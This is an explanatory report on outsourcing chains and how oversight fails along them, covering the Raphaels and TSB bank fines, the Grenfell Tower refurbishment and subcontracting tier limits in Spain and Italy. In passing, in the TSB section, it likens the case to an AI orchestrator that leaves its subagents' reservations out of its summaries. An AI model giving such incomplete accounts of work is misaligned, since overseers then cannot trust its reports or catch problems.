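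The outage lasted over eight hours and stopped 3,367 customers from using their cards. The processor declined 5,356 transactions worth £558,400. The worst affected were seasonal workers who received their weekly wages on the cards, many of whom had little or no other money to use that day. Their programme manager improvised a way to pay up to £250 into another bank account, but told only customers who phoned. Raphaels never investigated what the outage had cost its customers and offered them no compensation.

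### What Raphaels knew about the recovery plan

Raphaels did not know that its cards relied on only two of the seven instances, but it had enough information to ask. In April 2014 a smaller failure at the same processor had affected 57 of the bank's customers. The processor reported that a weakness in its backup arrangements had stopped the system from continuing to run, and that staff had to restart it manually. Raphaels agreed to hold monthly meetings with the processor but did not look into the cause.

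Also in 2014, someone at the bank read the processor's recovery plan and noted, with some concern, that nobody could invoke it when a system broke down in the ordinary course of business. The regulators found no evidence that anyone followed this up. Together, the note and the incident report described most of what went wrong on Christmas Eve.

The bank's routine checks covered only the programme managers. Its annual form did not mention processors, and its questionnaire on recovery planning did not ask about subcontractors. None of the three affected managers had filled in the questionnaire. Raphaels relied on the managers to check the processor but did not tell them what to check. In the year before the outage, it reviewed two of them and found that neither was monitoring the processor adequately.

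### How the regulators set the fines

Both regulators began with the bank's revenue, took a percentage for the seriousness of the breach, and then adjusted the result.

| Step | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £9,629,689, from card programmes between April 2014 and December 2016 | £11,444,000, from the whole bank in 2016 |
| Share taken for seriousness | 10% | 10% |
| Increase for aggravating factors | 15% | 40% |
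| Discount for settling early | 30% | 30% |
| Fine | £775,100 | £1,121,512 |

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2019) explains the larger increase. On 12 November 2015, six weeks before the outage, the PRA had fined Raphaels £1,278,165 for failing to oversee a different outsourced service, the financing of cash machines. The bank's senior managers had asked for a review of all its outsourcing in April 2014, after the bank discovered the transactions that led to that fine. The PRA now doubted that the review had been adequate.

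The fines totalled about £1.9 million, more than three times the value of the declined payments. Raphaels paid them even though the faulty databases belonged to the processor, because British rules, like the EU's, leave a bank fully responsible for work it outsources.

### TSB and its sister company

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers under a contract that could run until 2024. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, partly because it expected to save money by moving TSB to a British version of its own system. Sabadell's computing subsidiaries in Spain and Britain, together called Sabis, would design, build and test the new system, move TSB's data to it and then run it.

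According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), Sabis had no experience of managing a large number of British subcontractors, but the project relied on 85 of them. Eleven supplied critical or important functions, and Sabis considered four of these critical to the migration. The regulators call the subcontractors "fourth parties" because they are one step beyond the bank's own supplier. Sabis was responsible to TSB for their work, and TSB had no contract with them for it.

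External consultants wrote more than 40 reports for TSB, and the memorandum on whether to go ahead ran to 972 pages. But TSB had committed itself to the project without a formal, comprehensive assessment of whether Sabis could do the work. Its list of 22 programme risks, unchanged from December 2016 onwards, did not explicitly cover the possibility that Sabis would fail to deliver.

In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still could not understand its exposure to the full Sabis service, including the subcontractors. Sabis acknowledged the problem. In February 2018 Sabis still had not finished a method of managing its suppliers that met TSB's policy, and TSB accepted that some of this work would happen after the migration. A few services, including cash machines and the mobile app, had already moved to the new system and suffered faults and slow repairs,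 but TSB did not reassess Sabis in response.

### From four confirmations to one paragraph

On 4 April 2018, just over two weeks before the planned migration, Sabis asked its four critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three had done so by the next day. Sabis then wrote to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, saying that the three had confirmed in writing, that it expected the fourth to do so, and that it felt comfortable about the few tests still to finish. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. On the same day TSB's board decided to give Lloyds notice, which ended TSB's option of running a copy of the Lloyds system instead.

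All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations listed tasks or tests that were not yet complete. The regulators described the confirmations as, to some extent, statements of good intention about the future. Sabis did not pass them to TSB at the time, and TSB did not check whether Sabis had examined them critically. The board's papers did not include Sabis's own letter. The board had one paragraph from Abarca, dated 17 April, which reported that Sabis was prepared and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the board approved the final steps towards migration.

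The assurance that reached the decision-makers therefore left out the subcontractors' reservations. An orchestrator can likewise omit its subagents' reservations when it summarizes their reports.

### The migration and its effects

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online and mobile banking failed for many people. They overloaded the telephone lines and queued in branches, where systems were also running slowly. TSB could not realistically go back to Lloyds.

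The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million of TSB's roughly 5.2 million customers. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB received 225,492 complaints about it in the following year and paid £32,705,762 in redress. The bank returned to normal business on 10 December, more than seven months after the migration.

It is hard to say how much of this better oversight of the subcontractors would have prevented. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the FCA's summary does not trace them to particular subcontractors. One important fault was in how two data centres worked together. TSB had planned to test both at once, but accepted Sabis's proposal to test only one. TSB's IT staff saw this as a technical matter and did not take it to the board. The FCA thought the full test would probably have found the fault. TSB is therefore weaker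 evidence than Raphaels of the danger of distant suppliers. The subcontractors mattered more to the recovery, because TSB, Sabis and the firms they needed for repairs had never properly rehearsed a failure together.

In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* points out that neither regulator had enforcement powers over Sabis. The PRA also rejected the idea that a bank can relax its checks because the supplier belongs to the same group.

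### One manager answers for the suppliers' suppliers

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca personally. Since 2016 Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to name a senior person for each key area of the business, who must take reasonable steps to make sure the area follows the rules. Abarca's listed responsibilities included the outsourcing relationship with Sabis, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB.

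The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) criticises him for not requesting updated confirmations from the subcontractors before the board's decision on 18 April, although he knew that some tests were outstanding when they gave the original ones. He also did not find out whether Sabis was monitoring and testing its critical subcontractors thoroughly, or have TSB formally reassess Sabis, although in October 2017 he had helped to write a report on the faults in the services that moved early.

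The PRA added that Abarca could not simply rely on the subcontractors having contracts that conformed to its outsourcing rules. It said a bank's actual oversight must "live up to the intent of the contract". This is the most important point in the case for flow-down clauses. Even if every subcontract had contained every required term, Abarca would still have been at fault for not checking whether the subcontractors could do what they had promised.

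The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the 2017–18 tax year, then reduced it from £116,600 to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

There are reasonable objections to singling him out. The board approved the timetable and, by the PRA's own account, did not challenge it enough. The risk and audit departments had also reviewed the programme, and another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing. In its notice to TSB, the PRA had itself warned against concentrating expertise in one person. If a board depends on one executive's word about 85 companies, the way the bank is organised is partly at fault. Hindsight is also a problem, since few people would have studied his paragraph if the migration had gone smoothly. He had also been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date, so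 he does not seem to have been indifferent to the risks.

Personal fines could even make oversight worse. A manager who fears a fine has a reason to collect more signed assurances from suppliers, and the many assurances TSB held did not prevent its failure.

Abarca's statement to the board was identical to the other executives' except that only his covered Sabis's readiness. The board had no other way to see the reservations he knew about. A fine on the bank alone would have fallen on its owner, Sabadell, rather than on the person who had vouched for the supplier. The PRA holds that senior managers may delegate work but not their responsibility for it.

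The PRA had good reason to fault Abarca for vouching for something he had not checked. Its claim that his failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption is harder to assess, because fresh confirmations from the subcontractors might well have missed a fault that appeared only when both data centres ran together.

### What British rules now require

Before either fine, the PRA's outsourcing rules required a supplier to supervise the outsourced work and a bank to keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier. Where the work called for it, the bank and supplier also had to keep a recovery plan and test the backup regularly.

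In its March 2021 supervisory statement, *SS2/21*, the PRA set out in more detail how it expects banks to comply. The chapter on sub-outsourcing largely follows the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines, including their terms on audit rights and notice of changes. A bank should assess the risks of subcontracting before it signs, and have a clear view of its supply chain. In its TSB notice, the PRA added that banks must be willing to audit subcontractors themselves in exceptional cases.

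A separate policy on operational resilience, also from 2021, requires banks to identify their most important services and set a limit on how much disruption to each they can tolerate. Since the end of March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible situations, including a supplier's failure.

The critical third parties regime, whose framework took effect on 1 January 2025, lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, which are companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The regulators have overseen them directly since 13 July 2026. The companies' duties include managing the risks in their own supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of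 First Critical Third Parties* (2026). It adds that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) warns banks not to treat designation as a substitute for their own checks.

In March 2026 the PRA also updated SS2/21 and published new reporting rules (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). From 18 March 2027 most banks must notify the PRA when they enter or significantly change a "material third-party arrangement", meaning one whose failure would seriously matter. The PRA's *Notification of Third-Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Amendment Instrument 2026* (2026) exempts some firms, such as credit unions with assets under £50 million. Banks will also report serious operational incidents in a standard way.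 The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) introduces matching rules, citing as one reason that many of the incidents firms report begin at third parties.

### Would these rules have caught either failure?

The resilience policy would probably have helped Raphaels most. A bank that has to work out how long its cardholders can go without their cards must also ask what happens when the processor breaks down. Even then, someone would have had to think of testing a partial failure, which neither the bank nor the processor did before 2015.

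SS2/21 would have made less difference. Raphaels already had the four-hour limit, the right to see the recovery plan and a say in the choice of processor, and it made little use of them. The new incident reports would not have helped either. The bank told the PRA about the Christmas Eve outage on the day it happened, and the 2014 failure that should have alerted the bank affected only 57 customers, probably too few to report. Unless many other banks used the same processor, the Treasury would have had no reason to designate it.

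TSB would have had to notify the PRA of its contracts with Sabis, but the PRA was already following the project closely. On 4 April 2018 the PRA told TSB it was concerned about the number of essential functions still missing. As an in-house supplier to one banking group, Sabis was unlikely to be designated, but the regulators could now examine any of the 85 subcontractors that were designated.

SS2/21 would have given the PRA a clearer basis for objecting in October 2017, when TSB's risk officer reported that the bank could not see the risks in its supply chain. The resilience policy would also have pushed TSB to rehearse a serious failure with Sabis and the subcontractors it needed for repairs. But neither specifies when a bank must postpone a migration. TSB's board would still have had to decide whether to go ahead based on the evidence its managers gave it, and even in 2018 it could have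 asked to read the four confirmations.

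## The Grenfell Tower refurbishment

After the TSB migration, regulators could name the manager who should have checked the bank's subcontractors. In the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, several firms had a duty to make sure the new outer walls resisted fire, and each believed another was checking. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the walls, and 72 people died.

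The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's second report (2024) examines the refurbishment firm by firm. The inquiry could not by law rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It quoted the contracts as background and judged most firms by what a reasonably competent firm in the same trade would have done.

### Who hired whom

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower and paid for the work. The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO) managed the building and acted as client, which made it the principal.

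| Position | Party | Job on the outer wall |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | TMO | Commissioned and oversaw the work |
| Prime contractor | Rydon | Responsible for all design and construction |
| First tier | Harley | Designed and built the outer wall |
| Second tier | Kevin Lamb, a self-employed designer | Drew the wall in detail |
| Second tier | CEP | Made the panels |
| Second tier | Osborne Berry | Installed the wall |
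| Third tier | Arconic | Sold the panel material to CEP |

Three other bodies worked alongside this chain. The architect, Studio E, worked first for the TMO and then for Rydon. Exova, a fire engineering firm, advised the TMO. The council's building control department had to check the work against the building regulations, a duty it owed to the public rather than under a contract.

### What the wall had to do

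The regulations required outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height. Government guidance described two main ways to comply. The first was to follow a set of rules, which allowed only insulation of limited combustibility on a building with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground. The second was to show that the whole cladding system had passed a large fire test. Most witnesses who gave evidence about the design thought the team had taken the first route or did not know which it had taken.

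The finished wall did not comply. Its insulation was combustible, and its panels were made of aluminium composite material, two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

### Before the prime contractor arrived

The TMO chose Studio E because the council had already used the firm on another project. It avoided a formal competition by capping the architect's early fees at £174,000 and deferring the rest. In May 2012 a resident asked whether Studio E had ever worked on tower blocks, and does not seem to have received an answer. The firm had never clad an occupied high-rise. Its lead architect told a colleague that it was "a little green on process and technicality".

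Studio E's contract made it responsible for choosing materials and for seeking to ensure that all designs met the law. The lead architect had not read the guidance on outer walls. He left the specification, which lists the materials, mainly to junior staff, who named a combustible insulation. They named zinc for the panels but asked bidders to price alternatives, including aluminium composite. In July 2014 the lead architect handed the daily running of the project to a colleague without warning him that nobody had checked the materials, and the colleague assumed that the lead architect had.

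Exova's task was to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbished building. In the third version, issued in November 2013, Exova gave a provisional opinion that the changes would not worsen the spread of fire over the outside of the building, and promised to confirm this in a later version, which it never produced. The strategy's description of the project did not mention the new cladding, and none of its recipients noticed that the strategy was incomplete. According to Inside Housing, nobody who drafted it had visited the tower. The inquiry held that Exova "bears considerable responsibility" for the building's dangerous condition.

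### From the TMO to Rydon

Rydon won the work in March 2014 under a design-and-build contract, which made Rydon, as prime contractor, responsible for the design as well as the construction. It promised that the finished building would comply with the regulations and accepted responsibility for the design work Studio E had already done for the TMO, so the fire requirement now bound Rydon in full. Its contracts manager did not seem to realise that this responsibility included Studio E's earlier mistakes.

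Rydon had little means of finding those mistakes. None of its staff on the project had substantive knowledge of the regulations, and three of the managers were doing their jobs for the first time. One site manager who oversaw the cladding assumed that every material on the outside of a building was "fireproof". Rydon chose Harley largely because it had used the firm before, and it never assessed the quality of Studio E's work.

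At a project meeting on 1 April 2014, Rydon's contracts manager agreed to contact Exova about further advice. The minutes wrongly recorded that the fire strategy was complete. He repeated the promise at later meetings but did not act on it. Rydon then decided to do without a fire engineer, probably to save money, and does not appear to have told anyone. After October 2014 the subject no longer appeared in the minutes, and the TMO did not ask what had happened.

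The fire requirement probably stopped being anyone's task at this point, if it happened at a single moment. Until then, the project's records showed that somebody still had to bring in a fire engineer. Afterwards, several firms still had a duty to get the wall right, but no document assigned the job of checking it to a particular person.

### From Rydon to Harley and below

In July 2014 Rydon engaged Harley with a letter of intent, which the two firms meant to replace with a full contract but never did. The letter contained a blanket flow-down clause, which carried over every term of the main contract that was relevant to Harley's work. Courts have disagreed in some American cases about how much such a clause passes down. There was little doubt here, because Harley's owner accepted that his firm had its own obligation to check that the specified materials met the regulations.

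Harley did not make the check. It had not read all the documents attached to the letter, and it assumed that Studio E had already approved anything in the specification. Harley's owner thought his design manager had looked into the materials, but the design manager said he had never considered the question.

The links below Harley were weaker still. Kevin Lamb drew the wall without a formal contract and believed that others had chosen the materials before he joined. He did not know what the core of the panels was made of and did not try to find out. Osborne Berry installed the wall without written terms. Its workers badly fitted many of the cavity barriers, the strips that block fire in the gap behind the panels. Neither Harley nor Rydon noticed, although they had many chances to look before the insulation hid the faults.

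The product certificate for the panels did pass along the chain. Arconic sent it to Harley in April 2014, specifically to support the panels' use on Grenfell Tower, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that it went from Harley to Rydon and Studio E. Its front page could give the impression that the panels met the guidance, but later pages showed that it covered only certain colours, not the one used on the tower, and stated that the certificate alone could not establish how a complete wall would perform in a fire. Nobody at Harley or Studio E read it carefully while working on the tower.

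### Substitutions and unanswered questions

The panels were changed from zinc to aluminium composite to save money. Harley had promoted the composite panels because it knew the product well and could predict its cost. Its relationship with Arconic also allowed it to offer a large discount, which helped Rydon win the contract. Studio E learned of the plan around March 2014 but did not investigate the replacement.

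Harley also replaced the specified insulation with another product from the same manufacturer without consulting Studio E. In 2015, when supplies ran late, it ordered some insulation from a different company, Kingspan, and installed it without telling anyone. Harley did not ask Rydon for permission to use it until around the end of that year. Rydon readily agreed without making its own inquiries, and told neither the TMO nor building control.

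Fire safety information also failed to move up the contracting chain. In November 2014 the TMO's project manager asked Rydon whether the new cladding was fire retardant. She asked a similar question in April 2015, and Rydon seems to have answered neither. The cavity barrier manufacturer emailed Harley that the design around the windows contained a "weak link for fire". The email reached three people working for Harley, including its owner, and none of them acted on it. In March 2015 Harley's design manager wrote that the panels would disappear rather quickly in a fire, but he did not ask whether they were suitable.

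Rydon and Harley had already seen the danger on a smaller scale. In January 2012 a fire broke out at Taplow House, a London tower they had clad together. Cavity barriers around the windows helped keep that fire out of the wall. Harley's drawings for Grenfell left out the barriers around the windows.

### Building control

Almost everyone expected building control to catch any mistake. Rydon's contracts manager called it a "resource" that Rydon was entitled to rely on because Rydon was paying a fee. Studio E, which handled the application to building control, sent out-of-date drawings and supplied further information in pieces. It never sent a complete list of the materials in the wall, and building control did not learn that the panels had polyethylene cores.

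The department could have rejected the plans or demanded more information, but the inquiry found that it saw its job as helping applicants finish their projects. Its managers had no formal way of tracking applications, and the officer on the case kept poor records. The inquiry called building control "the last line of defence" and found that it "wholly failed" to protect the public. The council, which owned the tower, admitted that its officers' work had fallen below a reasonable standard.

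### How the firms defended themselves

Studio E argued that Harley, as the specialist, had designed the cladding, and that Studio E had reviewed Harley's drawings only for "architectural intent", or whether they matched the look of the original design. But Studio E's agreement with Rydon required it to seek to ensure that all designs complied with the law. The firms signed that agreement in February 2016, almost two years after Studio E began working for Rydon, when most of the work was finished.

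Studio E also pointed out that many other buildings had similar materials. It criticised the inquiry's expert, a former president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, for his lack of experience with cladding towers. Studio E had a point, because he accepted that his experience was limited and that architects generally did not know how dangerous these panels were. He first thought that an architect could fairly rely on the certificate's front page, but he changed his mind while giving evidence, and the inquiry accepted his revised view. The inquiry was less interested in what Studio E knew at the start than in its failure to find out. The guidance that Studio E had not read was short and freely available.

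Harley said that it had no formal contract, had not read all of the attached terms and had followed common practice. The inquiry replied that a firm must understand what it has agreed to, however complex the terms. Harley's owner believed that a product rated "Class 0", a grade that mainly concerns a product's surface, was safe on a building of any height, and the inquiry conceded that other cladding firms may have thought the same. But by the summer of 2014, early enough for Harley to change the design, an industry body had published a note stating that every element of a wall like Grenfell's needed to be of limited combustibility.

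Rydon relied on having hired specialists. The inquiry criticised it for having nobody who could judge their work, but did not object to hiring specialists, since no prime contractor can employ experts in everything. Rydon had conceded that, in substance, it gave the TMO only a management service.

The TMO described itself as an unsophisticated client that depended on its advisers. The inquiry largely accepted this, and blamed the choice of panels on the firms that should have known what the panels were. But the TMO had turned down the chance to hire a professional project manager and done the job itself, without the necessary skills. It also had a legal duty to make sure its designers were competent, and the inquiry found no evidence that the TMO knew this.

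### Why the contracts did not produce a check

The inquiry's lawyers found that the contracts of Rydon, Harley and Studio E made each firm responsible for the wall. These duties overlapped. Overlapping duties help an injured party after something goes wrong, because it can pursue several firms. During the work, they can make mistakes more likely, because each firm can reasonably expect another to do the checking. Experiments on teams of AI agents, covered in a later section, have found a similar effect.

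The contracts also did not require anything that would have revealed the missing check. A promise to "seek to ensure" that designs comply does not show whether the firm has studied any fire tests. If Rydon had required a signed explanation of how the wall met the fire requirement, with the test results attached, before Harley could order panels, Harley would probably have discovered that it could not write one. A user of AI agents could similarly ask one named subagent to check a limit and return its evidence before the work continues.

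Rydon could have used a simpler tool, a matrix of responsibilities, which is a table that lists each decision in a project and the firm that must make it. The inquiry found that without one it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, for Rydon to make sure that its subcontractors understood their separate responsibilities, or for Rydon itself to know who was responsible for what. It described the result as a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". A matrix would not have given Rydon expertise, but with one Rydon could hardly have overlooked that no firm was listed for the fire performance of the outer wall.

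Rydon might also have paid more attention if its own customer had been at risk, but the people in danger were the residents, who had no contract with Rydon. The inquiry remarked that it was "of no comfort to them" that Rydon remained responsible to the TMO. Shortening the chain would not have helped much either, since the check was already missing at the top. Caps on the number of tiers, which the next section covers, address other problems.

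### Duties attached to roles

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry notes that after the fire, the government banned panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the outer walls of buildings of any height. The government also restricted the outer walls of buildings over 18 metres to materials that do not burn or barely burn. These rules remove some of the decisions that Studio E and Harley got wrong. To deal with the remaining decisions, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, and regulations made in 2023 attached duties to named roles on almost all building work in England.

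- **The client** must arrange for the project to be planned and managed so that it complies with the regulations. If there is more than one contractor, it must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. ("Principal" here means "lead".)
- **The principal designer** must take all reasonable steps to make sure that the design, if built, would comply.
- **The principal contractor** has the same duty for the construction work.
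- **Every other designer and contractor** must take all reasonable steps to make its own part comply.

Anyone who appoints a designer or contractor must first take reasonable steps to check that it is competent. When the work ends, the principal designer and the principal contractor must each sign a statement that they have done their duty. A contract can settle who pays for a breach, but it cannot transfer the duty. Breaking the regulations can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

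Attaching duties to roles by law solves only part of the Grenfell problem, because the law already did this for some duties. Under the 2007 construction health and safety rules, the TMO had to appoint competent designers, and Rydon had to plan and co-ordinate the work safely. Neither did so properly. The 2023 rules give a lead designer an express duty to see that the whole design meets the building regulations. This makes it harder for an architect to claim that it reviewed only the appearance, but an architect that does not know its duty can still neglect it.

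For refurbishment done since June 2022, the Act also lets the owner of a home sue a firm whose work has made the home unfit to live in, even if the owner has no contract with that firm. The owner has 15 years to bring the claim.

### Approval stages and a kept record

The stronger change applies to higher-risk buildings, which have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. For these buildings, a national Building Safety Regulator replaces the local council's building control department. At Grenfell, the council owned the building, paid for the work and approved it.

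A new higher-risk building must pass three stages, called gateways. The developer must deal with fire safety when it seeks planning permission, obtain the regulator's approval before construction starts, and obtain a completion certificate before people move in. Major work on an existing tower also needs approval before it starts and a certificate when it is finished. During the work, the contractor must record changes to the approved plans, notify the regulator of some, and wait for its approval of major ones. The people responsible for the building must keep an accurate digital record, which the government calls the "golden thread", of its design and any later changes.

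Under the old system, a council normally had five weeks to pass or reject plans, but builders could start before it decided. Studio E carried out its only technical review of the design in October 2015, when the outer wall was 60% complete and correcting a mistake would have meant tearing down finished work.

If these rules had applied to Grenfell, Rydon would have had to explain how the wall resisted fire before it fitted any panels. Harley's use of Kingspan insulation would have had to be recorded, and probably reported to the regulator. The rules still depend on the regulator studying the application properly, which the council did not do. But requiring approval has an advantage over a contractual duty, because the work cannot continue if the regulator does not reply. Under the EU's rules for banks, by contrast, a bank that does not reply to a supplier's notice is treated as having accepted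 the change.

### Delays

Stopping work until someone replies is expensive if the reply is slow. The regulator is meant to decide within 12 weeks on a new building and eight weeks on work to an existing one. In 2025 many decisions took far longer, and developers complained that empty sites were costing them money and that fewer homes were being built, particularly in London.

In December 2025 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee criticised the delays. Some of the delayed work was the removal of dangerous cladding, so rules written because of Grenfell were leaving some residents in unsafe buildings for longer. The committee also thought that small jobs, such as refitting a bathroom in a tall block, did not need such a demanding process. The regulator blamed part of the delay on applications that did not show how the building would comply. If that is right, some designers still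 cannot explain how their buildings would comply, which nobody asked at Grenfell, and the delays are partly a sign that the check is working.

The government had already announced changes in June 2025, including a faster process and more staff. In January 2026 the regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety authority, and became a separate body. Approval speed is easier to measure, but it will take much longer to find out whether the approved buildings are safer.

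### The criminal investigation

More than nine years after the fire, nobody has faced criminal charges over the refurbishment. On 30 September 2026 the police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 20 companies and organisations and 54 individuals, and other possible offences include fraud and misconduct in public office (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). The organisations include the housing ministry and the council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Prosecutors have promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027.

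The journalist Peter Apps (2026) called the police investigation "glacial" in *Grenfell police investigation moves forward*. The investigation is slow partly because of how the firms divided the work. Lawyers expect the number of possible defendants and the complex chains of responsibility to make the cases hard to build, according to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*. Prosecutors will have to prove what each defendant personally did wrong, and each can point to others who had the same duty. Prosecutors also cannot simply reuse inquiry testimony, because the Attorney General promised at the start of the hearings that they would not use witnesses' own evidence against them.

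## How long a construction chain may be, and who pays

Limits on the number of tiers are meant to protect the workers at the end of the chain, and would have done little at Grenfell. Each firm in a long chain keeps part of the price, so the firm that does the work may have too little left to pay its workers properly or keep them safe. Spain limits the number of tiers. US federal law sets no such limit for public works, but it makes the prime contractor pay some debts of firms it never hired.

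### Spain's three tiers

Spain passed Law 32/2006 in October 2006, after years of high accident rates on building sites. Construction workers in the province of Barcelona had gone on strike on 29 September, partly to demand limits on subcontracting. The organisers said that 80% to 90% of the workforce took part, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. The main employers' confederation complained that the law was far removed from companies' economic reality and would make the labour market less flexible.

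According to the preamble of *Ley 32/2006, de 18 de octubre, reguladora de la subcontratación* (BOE, 2006), subcontracting brings in specialists and gives small firms a way into the industry, but needless subcontracting reduces margins until almost nothing remains for the last firm in the chain. That firm has to keep the workers safe, and it has the strongest temptation to employ them off the books.

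The owner of a site may hire as many contractors as it likes, and each of them may subcontract. First-tier and second-tier subcontractors may subcontract in turn, but a third-tier subcontractor may not. The law therefore limits depth and leaves breadth alone, so a prime contractor can still divide a job among fifty first-tier firms. (Some AI tools similarly limit how many layers of subagents can form, as a later section describes.)

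Some parties may not subcontract at all, whatever their tier. Self-employed people without employees must do the work themselves, as must firms that mainly supply labour, which bring no equipment of their own beyond hand tools and portable power tools. Such a firm still counts as a labour supplier if it uses another firm's crane. If the prime contractor hires a bricklaying gang of this kind, the chain ends at the first tier. These firms add little except workers, so subcontracting again would mostly add another margin.

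The law allows one extra tier when specialised work, technical complications or events outside anyone's control make it necessary. Suppose a third-tier firm digging a basement hits rock that only a blasting specialist can remove. The architects or engineers the owner has appointed to direct the work must approve the specialist beforehand and record their reasons. The prime contractor then tells the safety coordinator and the workers' representatives, and reports to the labour authority within five working days. Self-employed people and labour-only firms can use this exception only for force majeure. The owner commits an offence if its architects or engineers approve an extra tier that plainly lacks a valid reason.

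Every firm must also have its own organisation, direct its own workers, employ people trained in safety and join a public register. Firms that regularly work as contractors or subcontractors need at least 30% of their staff on permanent contracts, a quota that began at 10% and rose over three years. The register relies on a declaration signed by the firm's own representative, so it has the same weakness as the scores American defence suppliers give themselves.

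### The site book and the shared liability

Each prime contractor must keep a subcontracting book at the site. The book lists every subcontract in date order, with the subcontractor's tier, who hired it, what it is doing and who directs its workers. It also records when the subcontractor received its part of the safety plan, and any approval of an extra tier. The owner, the labour authority, the workers' representatives and every firm on the site may read it.

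An inspector can therefore compare the people at work with the entries in one book, whereas the Pentagon has struggled to learn who its lower-tier suppliers are. This comparison is slightly too favourable to Spain, because the book covers firms that do building work, not those that only sell materials, so it would not have traced the F-35's magnet alloy. The book also depends on subcontractors reporting new hires upwards, through the firms that hired them. Failing to report is a serious offence, and giving false information that leads to illegal subcontracting is a very serious one.

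Each firm must check that the firms it hires are registered and respect the limit. If a subcontractor hires an unregistered firm or adds a forbidden tier, that subcontractor and the prime contractor are jointly liable for wages and social security contributions arising from the contract. A worker or the social security system can pursue either of them for the whole amount. Like the duties English law attaches to roles, this liability comes from statute, so the firms cannot remove it by agreement.

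This gives the prime contractor a reason to check its own book. Under the 2006 act, it is liable for unpaid wages on the site only if the rules on registration or tiers have been breached. Other Spanish labour law, which the act leaves in place, covers some of the remaining cases.

### Accidents and pay further down the chain

The preamble refers to numerous studies of construction accidents but names none of them. It says that no single cause explains the accidents and suggests only that subcontracting "may" be one factor. It gives no accident rates by tier. The claim that margins vanish at the bottom of the chain is arithmetically plausible. If three successive firms each keep 10% of what they receive, a €100,000 job reaches the fourth firm as €72,900. But the preamble does not measure how often this happens, or whether the fourth firm would have spent the €27,100 kept by the others on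 safety.

Temporary work could also explain a higher accident rate among lower-tier firms. *Construction in Spain*, a study of labour in the industry, found that construction accounted for more than 20% of the country's temporary employment and had the highest rate of temporary employment of any sector. A worker who is on site for only three weeks may be at greater risk because the site is unfamiliar, however long the chain. Long chains and temporary contracts often go together, so a higher accident rate in the lower tiers would not by itself show that the number of tiers caused the accidents.

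The evidence on pay has the same gap. In testimony published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Rachid, a farm worker in Spain, described an intermediary that charged each worker €0.50 per hour worked, €6 a day for transport and up to €180 a month for overcrowded housing. Someone working 20 eight-hour days a month would pay up to €380. His account shows how an intermediary can profit from workers' wages, but not that pay falls steadily from one tier to the next.

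The European Labour Authority's *Law on subcontracting in the construction sector (LSCS)* (2023) credits the Spanish law with ensuring that firms operate on a declared basis and with helping to prevent accidents. That judgement covers the whole law, including the register and the requirement for a minimum organisation, and does not isolate the effect of the limit on tiers. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable, because the law exempted projects already under way when it took effect in April 2007, and Spain's building boom collapsed soon afterwards. The collapse would have reduced the number of accidents under any law, since there were fewer sites and fewer people working on them.

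A better test would compare injuries per hour worked among firms doing similar jobs at different tiers. The subcontracting books record the tier but not hours or injuries, so researchers would have to match them with other records. Without such a comparison, the case for three tiers rather than two or five rests on judgement.

### Italy's cap and the Vitali judgment

Italy's 2016 public procurement code limited subcontracting by value, allowing a contractor to subcontract no more than 30% of a public contract. This restricted how much of the work could leave the prime contractor, while Spain's limit restricts how many times the work can be subcontracted.

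The construction company Vitali bid to widen a stretch of the A8 motorway near Milan, a job worth about €85.2 million. The motorway operator excluded Vitali because it planned to subcontract more than the 30% cap, or roughly €25.6 million. Vitali sued, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the cap was lawful. The Court held in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 26 September 2019* (2019) that the EU's 2014 procurement directive did not allow it.

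The Italian government had argued that criminal organisations use subcontracts to get into public works, and that limiting the subcontracted share would make these contracts less attractive to them. The Court accepted that fighting the mafia could justify restricting subcontracting, and that a cap might help. It objected that this cap applied to every contract, whatever the industry, the type of work or the identity of the subcontractors. A public buyer had to exclude a bidder who exceeded the cap, even if the buyer had checked all the subcontractors and found nothing wrong.

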